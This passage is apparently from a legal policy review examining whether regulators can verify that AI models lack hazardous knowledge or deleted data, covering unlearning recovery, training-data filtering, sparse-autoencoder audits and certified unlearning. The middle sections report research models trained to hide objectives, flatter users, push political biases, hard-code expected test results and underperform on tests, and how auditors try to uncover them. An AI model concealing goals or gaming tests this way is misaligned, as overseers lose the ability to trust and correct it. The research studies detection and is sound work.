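A deeper limitation of RMU as a way to comply with a content duty is that its formula does not reward removing facts from the weights. The training only has to change the activations at one layer, and it adjusts the weights in that layer and a couple of layers before it. The later layers keep whatever they had learned about viruses, although they no longer receive the input that would normally bring it out. The method therefore stops the model from using the knowledge, but someone may still be able to recover it.

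### Removed knowledge that came back

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others. The retrained facts gave no help in working out the others, so a correct answer had to come from something still in the weights. The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

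The result concerned the methods of 2024, and it changed what researchers count as evidence. If a model fails a test after unlearning, it does not readily produce the answers, but to show that the information is gone, a tester has to try to recover it and fail. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust when tested on facts added to a model shortly before the test than on facts learned in the original training. An auditor who planted harmless facts in a model and checked whether unlearning removed them could therefore overestimate how well it removed other information.

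Knowledge can also come back without anyone trying to recover it. Many companies and users compress a model before running it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. The software rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 values available within its group. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show that this rounding can undo unlearning by erasing the small changes it made to the weights. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the smallest gap between neighbouring values was about 0.00084, while common unlearning methods changed a typical weight by roughly 0.000001.

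Suppose a compressed model can store only values spaced 0.00084 apart. A weight of 0.010000 rounds to 0.01008. Unlearning changes the weight to 0.010001, which also rounds to 0.01008, so the compressed model has the same weight as if nobody had edited it. Only the few weights that lie almost exactly midway between two values end up different.

Sadhu and colleagues compressed models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material, and found that this restored some of the knowledge where the unlearning method had achieved real forgetting. They report a recovery of up to 5 percentage points in the abstract and 6 to 7 in the introduction, which is between 7 and 9 per cent of the questions after correcting for guesses. They cite earlier work as finding a much larger effect, with up to 83 per cent recovery. The effects of other methods survived compression, but mostly because those methods had hardly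 changed the model, lowering scores on the dangerous material by 1.6 points on average. When the researchers pushed those methods harder, the models' general knowledge scores fell to roughly the level of guessing.

As a remedy, Sadhu and colleagues propose looking for the parts of the network that contribute most to the dangerous answers, editing only those (about 3 per cent of the parameters), and making every edit large enough to survive rounding. With this method, compression lowered the biology score by a further 4 points instead of raising it. They also measure how much the internal pathways behind the answers have changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 or more means the original pathway has gone. Their method scored 1.14, but editing the same number of randomly chosen parameters scored 0.74, so a high score partly reflects general damage. They accept that this measure alone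 is not enough to certify erasure.

The compression result means that a developer could pass a test on the full model and publish the weights, and the hazardous knowledge could then resurface when someone else compresses them. If the law prohibits releasing a model that "contains" the knowledge, the developer could argue that the released file passed the test. The better answer is that the file contained the knowledge all along, because rounding numbers cannot add facts about viruses. A capability duty would cover this case more directly if it required tests on the versions that people are likely to run.

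### Keeping the material out of the training data

The most direct alternative to unlearning is to leave the hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

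The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps. They lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training. This is because retraining an unlearned model can recover knowledge it still has, while a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

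This is much better evidence that knowledge is absent than a low score after unlearning. A developer can show what it removed, compare the model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and state how much retraining the model withstood. But the evidence covers only the threats the filter was designed for, in fairly small models. And although 300 million tokens is a lot of text, someone with more data and patience could presumably go further.

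The experiment also shows that compute is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Training one of these models on about 550 billion tokens took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold in California and New York is more than 4,000 times that, and the EU's is over 400 times that. None of these rules would have covered the unfiltered models, even though they had learned much more of the biology than the filtered ones. A compute threshold makes sense as a rough way to find the most capable models, which are the most likely to help with a whole project, but it would be a bad way to enforce a ban on knowledge.

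The Chinese company Moonshot has now tried filtering on a large released model, with a less encouraging result. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain over that model.

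The filter may have missed a lot, but a likelier explanation is that hacking depends less than biology on specialist facts. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and write programs already has most of what it needs to break into a computer. Filtering out those skills would make it a bad programmer. Kimi would comply with a process duty to remove attack material from the training data but fail almost any serious capability test. Whether it "contains" knowledge of hacking depends on whether that means documents about attacks or the ability to carry one out.

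### Confining knowledge to weights that can be removed

Filtering also depends on labels. A classifier that checks billions of documents will miss some, and a large model may learn a lot from the few that get through. Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make training more tolerant of such mistakes. Their method reserves some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a passage labelled with that subject, the software updates only the reserved weights. After training, it sets those weights to zero.

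Reserved weights have an advantage over filtering when, for example, a document about viruses is mislabeled as ordinary text. A filter would leave the document in the training data, and the model would learn from it like any other. With reserved weights, the model already relies on those weights for biology, so much of what it learns from the document tends to end up there too and is removed when they are deleted.

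Shilov and colleagues removed one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method struck a better balance between forgetting the subject and keeping everything else than filtering the training data did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

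The method is attractive for law because engineers decide before training where the network will store biology, so they do not have to search for it afterward. A company could also keep the complete version for vetted laboratories and publish the version without the reserved weights. But an inspector who finds that the reserved weights are all zero still has to test whether some of the knowledge ended up elsewhere. The models were also small, with around 250 million parameters or fewer, and they lost biology as a whole. Separating the biology of weapons from the biology of vaccines would be much harder.

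The evidence for filtering is more persuasive so far, because it has worked in larger models and against heavier retraining. Reserved weights may suit subjects where labelling is unreliable, if later work shows that they remain effective at scale. Neither method helps with a model that is already trained.

### Could a law require the absence of hazardous knowledge?

If a legislature nevertheless provided that "no person shall release a model that contains hazardous knowledge", it would first have to say which knowledge is hazardous. Knowing how a virus enters human cells helps people design vaccines, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. A list broad enough to cover most of what an attacker needs would also take ordinary medicine out of the model. A very precise list would be dangerous to publish, which is why Li and colleagues left their most sensitive questions out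 of WMDP.

California and New York avoided part of this difficulty by excluding some information from their definition of catastrophic risk. The exception covers information that a model outputs if the public can already get it, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Many WMDP questions concern published science, so a ban on hazardous knowledge enforced with WMDP could punish a developer for facts that SB 53 excludes. The exception would probably not cover a model with the dangerous capability to combine scattered findings into a workable plan and correct the user's mistakes along the way, because no public source offers that help in a similar form.

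Inference causes more trouble, because a model may work out a poison recipe that appeared nowhere in its training data. If "contains" means that somebody can recover the recipe from the model, the weights contain everything the model can derive, and they would contain more whenever a user gave the model more time to reason. A ban on those terms would amount to a ban on models that are good at chemistry. If "contains" instead refers to the documents the model was trained on, the developer complies even though users can still get the recipe from the model.

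O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had supplied it. A model whose weights lack the knowledge may therefore give much the same help as one that has it. A duty defined by what the weights contain would miss this. SB 53 handles it better, because it excludes harm caused in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. A model that finds a technical paper and turns it into instructions for a beginner presumably does contribute. A test can detect this kind of help only if it gives the model the tools its users will have.

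A narrower duty remains possible for models whose weights anyone can download, where output filters offer no protection. The law could name a few subjects, require the developer to filter them from the training data, and have independent testers retrain the model with a stated amount of text and computing. The model would pass if it then did no better on those subjects than a model that had never learned them and was retrained in the same way. This resembles the European test for personal data, which depends on what someone could recover with reasonable effort. O'Brien's results suggest that this duty could work for parts of biology, but Kimi's results suggest that it would achieve little for hacking.

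The main obstacle is the need for a comparison model. O'Brien's team could train several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and compare them. A company with one enormous model has no equivalent version trained without the material, and training one would mean paying twice for the most expensive step in building the model.

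## Tests of whether auditors can find a given concept inside a model

A regulator who wanted to enforce a ban on hazardous knowledge, or any other duty about what a model represents, would need auditors who can find a particular concept inside the model. Researchers have measured how well this works using concepts they defined or planted themselves, so they knew the right answer. Finding a concept is easy when the auditor has labelled examples of it and much harder when they don't know what to look for. It is also hard to describe a concept's location in a way another auditor could check, because the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on chance.

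### Twenty-six concepts from trade secret law

Lawyers who argue from precedent compare the facts that mattered in earlier cases. CATO, a catalogue long used in AI and law research, describes trade secret disputes with 26 such facts, called factors, each favouring one side. For example, it helps the plaintiff to have taken concrete security measures (F6), and it helps the defendant if others could learn the secret by reverse engineering the product (F16). Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 factors inside three small language models whose weights anyone can download.

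One AI model wrote short passages about invented companies, a second labeled the factors in each passage, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages that contain a factor and 901 that contain none. Human review of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. Half of the passages were used to train classifiers and the other half to test them.

For each factor, Zhang and Ashley ran the passages through a model, averaged the activations at one layer over each passage, and trained a linear probe to tell whether the factor was present. They scored the probes by AUC, the measure used in the X-ray studies, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. At the best of three layers, the probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

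They then asked whether a few features from a sparse autoencoder would do instead of the full activations. The autoencoders were public ones with between 16,384 and 65,536 features each. For every factor, the researchers picked the features that best separated the training passages and tested them on the rest. These are the average scores at the middle layer:

| What the classifier could read | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
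|---|---|---|---|
| Five features chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

The paper comes about as close as anyone has to locating legal concepts inside a model. It lists the best single feature for each of the 26 factors in each of the three models, 78 locations in all. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the best feature for F16 is feature 790 at layer 9.

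Even with an AUC of 0.95, most of the passages a detector flags can be false positives if the factor is rare. If the scores for passages with and without the factor follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector can flag 88 per cent of the passages that contain the factor and 12 per cent of those that don't. In a case file of 1,000 passages, 20 of which contain the factor, it would flag about 18 correctly and 120 wrongly. Zhang and Ashley recommend that later work also report error rates at fixed thresholds.

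### Familiar words or legal facts

A simple classifier that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words, with no access to any model's activations, also scored almost perfectly. One passage about missing security measures describes a company that keeps its specifications "on a shared drive with no access controls", and a classifier can label that correctly from the wording, without any knowledge of trade secret law. The probes may therefore have detected the wording of the passages, which any language model's activations will reflect, rather than the legal fact. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing this with passages that keep the words but change the facts, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

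Some of the locations also fail to separate facts that the law treats differently. F25 means that the defendant reverse engineered the product, while F16 means only that somebody could have. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for both is feature 20148 at layer 7. An auditor who saw this feature activate could tell that a passage was about reverse engineering, but not whether the defendant had done it. Other factors are spread over several features. For F14, the defendant's use of restricted materials, the best single feature in that model scored 0.861 and the best five together scored 0.970.

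The random features in the table are a weak comparison, because the researchers chose the winning feature as the best of tens of thousands of candidates but drew the random ones without any such selection. With so many candidates, some will match almost any concept by luck. A stricter control would pick the best feature from an untrained autoencoder. The researchers also chose the best layer for each of the 78 locations by its score on the test passages, which inflates the results. The effect is probably small, since the second-best layer typically scored only 0.011 lower.

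Real judgments are longer than these passages, mix several factors, and include facts the parties dispute. Zhang and Ashley call their study a proof of concept on controlled narratives. They did not test whether suppressing or amplifying any feature changed a model's answers, so the study does not show whether the models use the information the probes detect.

### Searching for an objective that nobody has named

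The legal-factors study gave its classifiers thousands of labelled examples, but an auditor who suspects that a developer has hidden something has none. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder task by having four teams investigate a model without knowing what its trainers had done to it.

Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The trainers taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to hide these beliefs (*Diff Mining*, 2026). The model's hidden objective was to exploit the supposed preferences. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this objective.

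These audits use tests of the model's behaviour, analysis of its training data, and sparse autoencoders. Marks later wrote that searching by meaning, which needs no access to a model's internals, was a good alternative to autoencoders in this experiment. A regulator who can obtain a developer's training data may therefore learn more from reading it than from examining the weights.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. The result may also depend on what was hidden. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

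### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could run the search thousands of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising proposals to regulate AI. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

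The agent questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, and the tools made a large difference:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
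| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forcing the model's reply to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to a model's internals. They were better than ordinary chat only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average. Changing the activations to promote honesty was harmful because the models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

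Examining the model's internals helped in some cases. On a model trained on documents, the agent identified the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 of 16. But two of the prompting tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. There, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

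Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received training that directly penalised confessions. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A developer with a motive to hide something may also be able to make a model's internals misleading, so auditors who find nothing suspicious in them should not clear the model without other evidence, such as its training records.

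Even the best success rates overstate how useful such an audit would be to an enforcer. A list of ten guesses that includes the correct answer gives an investigator a good lead, but a regulator has to make one accusation and support it. A stronger agent might do better than the one tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model.

### False alarms and better results

An auditor can also report hidden objectives that a model does not have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which an auditor read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. One of the models was an ordinary Llama with no planted quirk. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor correctly found no quirk in only 8 per cent of trials. It usually reported a goal of maximising user engagement,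 which the model had made up. The auditor was correct in 49 and 53 per cent of trials under two other sets of instructions.

When a model's output describes a hidden goal, the auditor has no reference text to check it against. The auditor has to confirm the description by showing that the goal changes what the model does. This is less of a problem in copyright cases, where a court can compare the lyrics a chatbot produces with the original song.

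Other recent methods have done better, under easier conditions. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities that a model gives to words before and after its final training. It recovered some of the 52 beliefs planted in the model from the 2025 exercise. Spanish text brought up colour words, which matched a planted belief that reward models favour them in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems brought up a belief about how to write probabilities. The method requires an earlier version of the model, which a regulator would have to get from the developer, and the auditor has to try the right kind of text.

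*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it used, in smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. The researchers had screened thirteen models and kept only the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour in response to suitable prompts. The method may still miss subtler behaviours, and an auditor of a commercial model would not know which prompts to use for the screening.

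All of these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

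If a law names the concept it regulates, an auditor can usually collect labelled examples and train a probe. In 2025, two research groups tested whether a sparse autoencoder helps in that situation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They simulated an auditor who used a validation set to choose the best of several standard methods for each task, then measured how much the final score improved when the auditor could also choose probes built on autoencoder features.

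With plenty of data, the auditor chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using few examples, very unequal groups or wrong labels, and again found no average benefit from having the autoencoder available.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 for a safety task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They tested their classifiers on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team gave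 research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for some purposes.

Marks disputed part of this reasoning, arguing that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether the features are real. That is a fair scientific point, but a regulator mainly needs to detect the concept, and on this evidence a probe is cheaper and more accurate.

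Autoencoders are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have used these differences to separate the examples without detecting harm. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such flaws too. An auditor might reasonably use an autoencoder to form a suspicion, then check it with a probe and tests of the model's behaviour.

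### Whether the same feature comes back

Suppose a court found that Qwen3-8B relied unlawfully on some concept and ordered the developer to suppress "feature 790 at layer 9". Anyone with the same model and autoencoder could find this feature. But 790 is an index into the autoencoder, not the model, so it may refer to something else in an autoencoder trained by another expert.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training started. The order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one with the most similar available feature in the other. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and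 0 if they are at right angles. They did the pairing twice, once with the directions that detect features and once with the directions that write them back into the activations. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Those trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

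One of the features missing from the second autoencoder was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic description of it predicted well when it would activate, but its closest available match there responded to stray characters inside longer words. Even a feature found in both autoencoders gets a different number in each. The feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", was number 1817 in one and number 66 in the other.

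Barez and colleagues note that features that activate often and have a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, older autoencoders, which penalise the total size of the entries, were more stable than newer ones that keep a fixed number of the largest entries. The two Qwen autoencoders in the legal-factors study are of the newer kind.

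When Zhang and Ashley changed the sample of training passages, the selection of the best five features stayed much the same for 22 of the 26 factors in Qwen3-8B. But they used the same autoencoder throughout, so nobody yet knows how many of the 78 locations would have a counterpart in a newly trained autoencoder.

More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on small samples already rebuilt the model's activations well, so an expert could honestly report that an autoencoder works well even though most of its features would not reappear if it were trained again.

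### When there is more than one right answer

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of two autoencoders with the same training objective will match more and more closely if both are trained on enough data and reach the best solution. The proof assumes identifiability, which means that every best solution contains the same features apart from their order. The pentagon example shows why this assumption may fail. Features B and E together gave exactly the same activations as a weaker A, so it was impossible to tell from the activations alone which explanation was correct.

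Some disagreements may be less serious than the percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) presents evidence that unstable features lie within larger regions of the activation space that do recur. A court could then refer to such a region, meaning a group of directions taken together, with more confidence than to any single direction. But a group of directions is a less precise target, and suppressing all of it could also remove lawful functions.

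In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right features in artificial data. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and others very rare, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

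The same researchers trained autoencoders on real language models while forcing parts of them to stay random. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to remain close to its random starting point, with a similarity of at least 0.8. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones on the standard tests:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Kept close to random |
|---|---|---|
| How well a written description predicts when a feature activates | 0.90 | 0.87 |
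| How well a single feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely edits to features change one fact and leave others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Keeping directions "close to random" still leaves some room for learning, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. For an auditor, a convincing label and a high score are therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. The legal-factors study also lacks a control with random directions.

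A failed search is no more conclusive, for the reasons given earlier. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also notes that the autoencoder's design may not be able to express the distinction.

### Fixing the reference in advance

One way to avoid these problems is for everyone to use the same features. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on four language models at once, so that each feature has the same number in all four. To add a new model, they keep this "atlas" fixed and fit only a linear translation from its features to the new model's activations. They then use a second autoencoder to analyse whatever the atlas fails to explain, where anything peculiar to the new model should appear.

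They tested this method on two models in which they had planted three odd objectives, including advertising an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six runs. On one of the two models, the best matching feature from an ordinary autoencoder ranked twelfth, and the best from a method that compares two models ranked ninth. Suppressing the main directions they had found stopped the models from pursuing the objectives and left their other answers free of those objectives, so these directions evidently contributed to the behaviour.

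The result is among the best for this kind of method, but the auditors had information that a real auditor would not have ready. They ranked features by comparing answers that showed the planted objective with answers that did not. An atlas also treats as normal anything that all its reference models share. If all four had the same unlawful bias, the second autoencoder would not single it out.

A feature's number identifies it only within its own atlas. Wu and Che built two atlases from different sets of models and did not compare numbers between them. A court order that relied on a feature would therefore have to name the exact model version, the layer, the autoencoder or atlas, the feature's number, and the level of activation that counts. It should also attach test inputs with their expected results, so that another expert could confirm that the feature still responds to the same thing.

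Such an order could work against one company and one unchanging model, much as the FTC could order Everalbum to delete face embeddings because the company's engineers knew which files held them. It would become unreliable once the developer retrained the model, because the old autoencoder might no longer fit the new activations. A statute covering every developer's models cannot use feature numbers, so it would have to describe the concept in words and specify how to test for it.

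## Deletion orders and proof that data has left a model

Regulators already order companies to delete data that went into a model, although nobody can say which weights hold it. European law lets people demand the erasure of their own data, and in the US the FTC has made several companies destroy whole models. A regulator can check fairly easily that a company has destroyed a model, but it is much harder to check that one person's data is gone from a model still in use. Most tests for this give weaker evidence of removal than they seem to.

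### Erasure requests and destruction orders

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to make a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent or the company processed the data unlawfully. The right applies to a model only if the model holds personal data, such as Mia Müller's address in the earlier example. If Mia asks for erasure, deleting the source document does not change the model's weights. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that Article 17 does not specify how to test a trained model for remaining personal data.

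The FTC's orders avoid this problem by targeting the whole model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the agency first used the remedy in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, then in 2021 against Everalbum. In the next case, the FTC alleged that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through its weight-loss app Kurbo without properly notifying parents and obtaining their consent.

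WW paid $1.5 million. According to the FTC, it also had to destroy the children's data unless their parents later agreed to let WW keep it. Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that the order gave WW 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with the data, and to confirm this under penalty of perjury. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* notes that nothing indicated which algorithms, if any, the clause covered.

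In 2023 the FTC used the remedy against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had run face recognition in its shops. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, according to *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, an article by the privacy group EPIC. The FTC announced that Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and instruct third parties to do the same.

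### Why destroying a model is easier to verify

As with Everalbum, WW's training records should show which models the order covers. Each model is a file or set of files, so an investigator can search the company's servers for it and confirm that the product no longer uses it. Neither step requires interpreting the model's weights.

Destruction cannot be perfectly verified either. An employee may have kept a copy, or the company may have trained a smaller model on the old one's answers before deleting it. The words "in whole or in part" arguably cover that smaller model, but an investigator would learn of it only from records or a witness. The sworn statement helps because whoever signs it risks prosecution for lying.

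If the company removes only Mia's data from the model, the auditor can't check for a missing file. The auditor has to compare the model with the one the company would have had if it had never used her data. Retraining from scratch without her data, which researchers call exact unlearning, is the sure way to get that model. Since few companies could afford this for every request, most research concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. The auditor then has to judge how close the adjusted model comes to the retrained one.

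### What certified unlearning promises

Certified unlearning gives this closeness a mathematical definition, which Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, use to study enforcement. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same procedure can produce many different models. Let U be the model that unlearning produces, R the model that retraining without Mia's data produces, and S any set of possible models. The unlearning is certified at level (ε, δ) if, for every S,

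P(U in S) ≤ e^ε · P(R in S) + δ, and

P(R in S) ≤ e^ε · P(U in S) + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, each outcome is as likely after unlearning as after retraining, which is the most Mia could ask for. A larger ε lets the probabilities differ by a larger factor, and δ, which is usually tiny, allows rare exceptions to that limit.

The definition limits what any auditor can detect. Let S be the set of models that an auditor's test flags as still affected by Mia's data, and suppose the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of models retrained without her. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability that it flags the unlearned model is at most

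e¹ × 0.05 = 2.718 × 0.05 ≈ 0.136.

So any test with that false alarm rate detects the unlearned model at most 13.6 per cent of the time, even if the auditor has the weights and unlimited computing power.

That protects Mia well because it holds against attackers as well as auditors, but it is less convenient for a regulator. The certificate describes how often a procedure produces each outcome, so nobody can determine ε by inspecting one finished model. The regulator has to check the mathematical proof and then establish that the company ran the procedure.

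Large language models rarely meet the assumptions behind such proofs. The theory Lin and colleagues use requires the training loss to be strongly convex, or roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Removing one record then moves the lowest point by a calculable distance, and random noise can hide the difference. A language model's loss has many valleys, and a small change early in training may lead to a different one.

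The guarantee quickly becomes useless as the model grows or the bowl flattens. The bound on the accuracy lost to unlearning grows with the square root of the number of weights and with 1/λ³, where λ measures how steeply the bowl curves. Halving λ makes the bound eight times larger, and if the bowl has a flat direction, λ is zero and there is no bound. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 weights. With eight billion weights, the bound would be about a thousand times larger, even if everything else stayed the same.

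### Inspections and fines

Lin and colleagues model enforcement as a game. The company chooses ε and prefers a large value because thorough unlearning makes its model less accurate. The regulator chooses how many inspections to pay for. A company that fails any inspection pays a fine and has to unlearn properly. If the regulator never inspects, the company ignores deletion requests.

Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of one inspection. Under the formula, the regulator does best with about seven inspections if ε is 0.14, three if it is 1, and one or two if it is 3, because a higher ε means less careful unlearning, which is easier to catch. Below 0.05, inspecting costs more than it brings in. As a result, when fines are high and deletion requests increase, the company unlearns less thoroughly to protect its model's accuracy, and beyond a certain point the regulator should, oddly, inspect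 less often.

In the model, the regulator also scores higher when it announces the number of inspections in advance. But the score includes income from fines and savings on inspections, so it can rise while companies unlearn less.

The model is too optimistic about what inspections can find. The definition of certified unlearning puts two ceilings on detection, and Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor reaches the looser one. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate and δ = 0, the difference is large:

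| ε | Highest detection rate the definition allows | Rate Lin and colleagues' formula assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 42.4% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |

They also treat each inspection as an independent chance to catch the company, though they acknowledge that repeated tests of one model may make the same errors. A more basic problem is that the definition covers every possible test, including ten tests combined. If the ten together wrongly flag 5 per cent of retrained models, their chance of catching the company is still at most 13.6 per cent at ε = 1.

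An inspector who sees only the finished model can therefore catch a company that did almost nothing, but will seldom catch one that did some of the required work and skipped the rest. Fines may not make up for this gap in detection. Lin and colleagues cite the privacy group noyb's figure that only 1.3 per cent of EU data protection investigations between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

### When a membership test is evidence of deletion

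Without a certificate, researchers usually check deletion with membership inference, typically based on how easily the model predicts a record. They compare the deleted records with records the model never trained on. If the test cannot separate the two groups (an AUC close to 0.5), they often conclude that the model no longer retains the deleted records.

Gulati and Wunder checked that conclusion on models for which they knew the answer. They fine-tuned two small language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 documents each. Then they fine-tuned the original models again on all but 200 of those documents. A sound test should give about 0.5 for those 200, since the new models had not been fine-tuned on them.

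On scientific abstracts, the test gave 0.47 for both models. On books it gave 0.12 and 0.26, which would have made a company that had deleted everything correctly look as if it had not. The benchmark's "unseen" books came from a different population, so the test was partly detecting the type of book. When the researchers switched to unused books from the same source for one of the models, the result rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

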